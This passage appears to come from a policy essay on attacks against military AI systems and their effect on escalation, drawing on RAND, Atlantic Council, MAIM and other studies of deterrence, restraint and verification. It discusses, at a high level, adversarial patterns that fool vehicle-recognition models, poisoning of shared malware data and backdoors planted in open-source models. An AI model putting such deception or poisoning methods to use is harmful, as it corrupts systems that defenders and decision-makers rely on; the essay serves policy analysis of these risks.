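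Critics also complain that nobody has defined what would trigger sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI founder, for an international moratorium on advanced AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such a treaty would at least say what counted as a violation. Hendrycks and Khoja propose AI research that runs without people as the first trigger, and argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. They point out that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyber attack, even though the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response.

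This debate has little relevance to fooling a fielded model. Sabotage under MAIM would stop a rival from completing a particular kind of AI, and its success might be visible, for instance as a ruined data centre. A pattern on a tank leaves Red's AI running but makes it give a wrong answer, perhaps for an hour. Blue could accept the case for keeping data centres vulnerable and still harden its vehicle model, because that model has no bearing on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Poisoning is the closest of these attacks to MAIM sabotage because it corrupts a model during development, but the attacker usually wants the victim to finish the poisoned model and trust it.

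### What two studies of escalation found

RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry, examines attacks on fielded systems. A companion RAND study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force. The researchers analysed five scenarios to see how attacks on military AI or critical infrastructure might upset that stability. Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is.

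According to RAND's project summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, such attacks may tip the balance towards offence. Even the belief that British AI is vulnerable could make Britain's defence less credible to enemies and allies. An opponent might therefore gain from spreading doubt without fooling any model. Hoffman mentions a 2015 accusation that the security company Kaspersky had planted fake samples in a shared database so that competitors' programs would flag harmless files. Kaspersky denied it. Visible hardening can have a steadying effect because allies who trust Blue's systems have less reason to make other plans.

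The RAND study also discusses attribution. Learned models can fail without being attacked, so a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack, or the reverse, and non-state groups add more possible suspects. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The article doesn't say that anyone had tampered with the data. If a third country had, it could have brought two nuclear powers close to a clash without either knowing why.

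In her Atlantic Council study, Kunertova is less worried that AI itself will cause escalation. She drew on a survey of trends, expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and a set of future scenarios. Workshop participants considered seven responses to an imagined AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region. They favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber attacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They saw economic sanctions as a slower tool. They rejected a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics because it would be highly escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory. They thought an attack's target, damage and casualties matter, and that its use of AI makes little difference.

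By that standard, a pattern that keeps a drone from detecting a tank should seldom escalate a war, since it injures nobody directly. Kunertova cites earlier war games in which attacks on large drones were less likely to cause escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. But the workshop tested responses to an attack by AI, so its evidence on attacks against AI is indirect. Experts at a seminar may also be calmer than ministers deciding under time pressure. Kunertova warns that a force that can't operate without its AI may respond to an attack on that AI with more than a cyber attack. A force that lost its view of the battlefield in a crisis would also find it harder to know what had happened and who was responsible.

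The studies differ on what to tell an opponent. RAND wants clear red lines and channels of communication with adversaries. Kunertova wants NATO's members to agree on thresholds among themselves but to "deter by ambiguity", warning opponents that interference could have serious consequences without saying exactly which acts would trigger them. She also wants NATO to hide how its sensitive AI works, so that opponents can't judge what an attack would achieve.

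Ambiguity may discourage an opponent from testing how much it can get away with. It is riskier when the attack is hard to recognize, because Red could cross a line without knowing it and then see Blue's response as unprovoked. RAND's advice also has a drawback, since Red learns from a published line around a model that the model exists and matters. Blue might do best to publish lines for the few systems whose failure could start a nuclear war and stay vague about the rest.

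### Proposals for restraint

Saltini argues that states should keep AI out of the critical functions of nuclear command. She also describes how an attacker could influence nuclear decisions indirectly by deceiving an ordinary intelligence model whose reports reach nuclear commanders, who might then see a threat that didn't exist. In an extreme case, failures spreading through connected conventional systems could leave a government feeling that a limited nuclear strike was its last means of restoring deterrence. She recommends human oversight and a way to return to manual control.

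States could also promise not to attack AI connected to each other's nuclear command. To keep such a promise, Blue would have to know which of Red's systems are connected. RAND points out that conventional and nuclear communications are often entangled, so an attack on one may accidentally hit the other. Red could give Blue a list of the connected systems, but Blue might use it to choose targets, and Red would be tempted to include ordinary systems it wanted to protect. Separating nuclear from conventional communications would make the promise easier to keep but would require duplicate equipment.

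Hoffman calls on states to explore mutual restraint on the most destabilizing attacks on learned models. His examples of reckless behaviour include planting backdoors in widely used open-source models and flooding public collections of malicious software with false samples, which harms every defender who trains on them. States have a selfish reason to avoid some of these attacks, because their own engineers may use the same models and data. A ban on the attacks that states have most reason to avoid would be the easiest to negotiate but also the least necessary.

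Checking compliance is much harder than it was for missile defence. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, both governments relied on their own satellites and other monitoring, which could observe large radars and launchers. Satellites can't observe the retraining of a model, or a pattern made to fool a vehicle-recognition model until someone prints it. If Blue sent inspectors to check that Red's model resisted attack, or that it had been left vulnerable as agreed, they would need the same access to the model that an attacker wants.

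An agreement to limit AI development could be easier to verify than an agreement not to deceive the AI that armies already use, because large AI projects offer more to inspect. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of AI hardware and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These might reveal a huge training run, but a small team attacking vehicle models could work on ordinary computers.

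UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a looser approach called confidence-building measures, which can include exchanges of information and limits on military activity as well as verification. For example, Blue and Red could set up a hotline for reporting strange behaviour by AI near a border. Blue might say that one of its drones had malfunctioned, and Red could check the explanation against its own radar records. Red couldn't prove that Blue was telling the truth, but if the records showed that Blue had lied, Red wouldn't trust its next explanation.

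Some kinds of restraint are worthwhile even if a rival doesn't reciprocate. Ellison and colleagues suggest that European states limit the use of AI in decisions about force to signal to China that they want to cooperate. China couldn't easily confirm these limits, which weakens the signal. But a state that keeps AI out of its own nuclear command gains safety even if its rival doesn't believe it has done so, because there is no model in that system for anyone to deceive.
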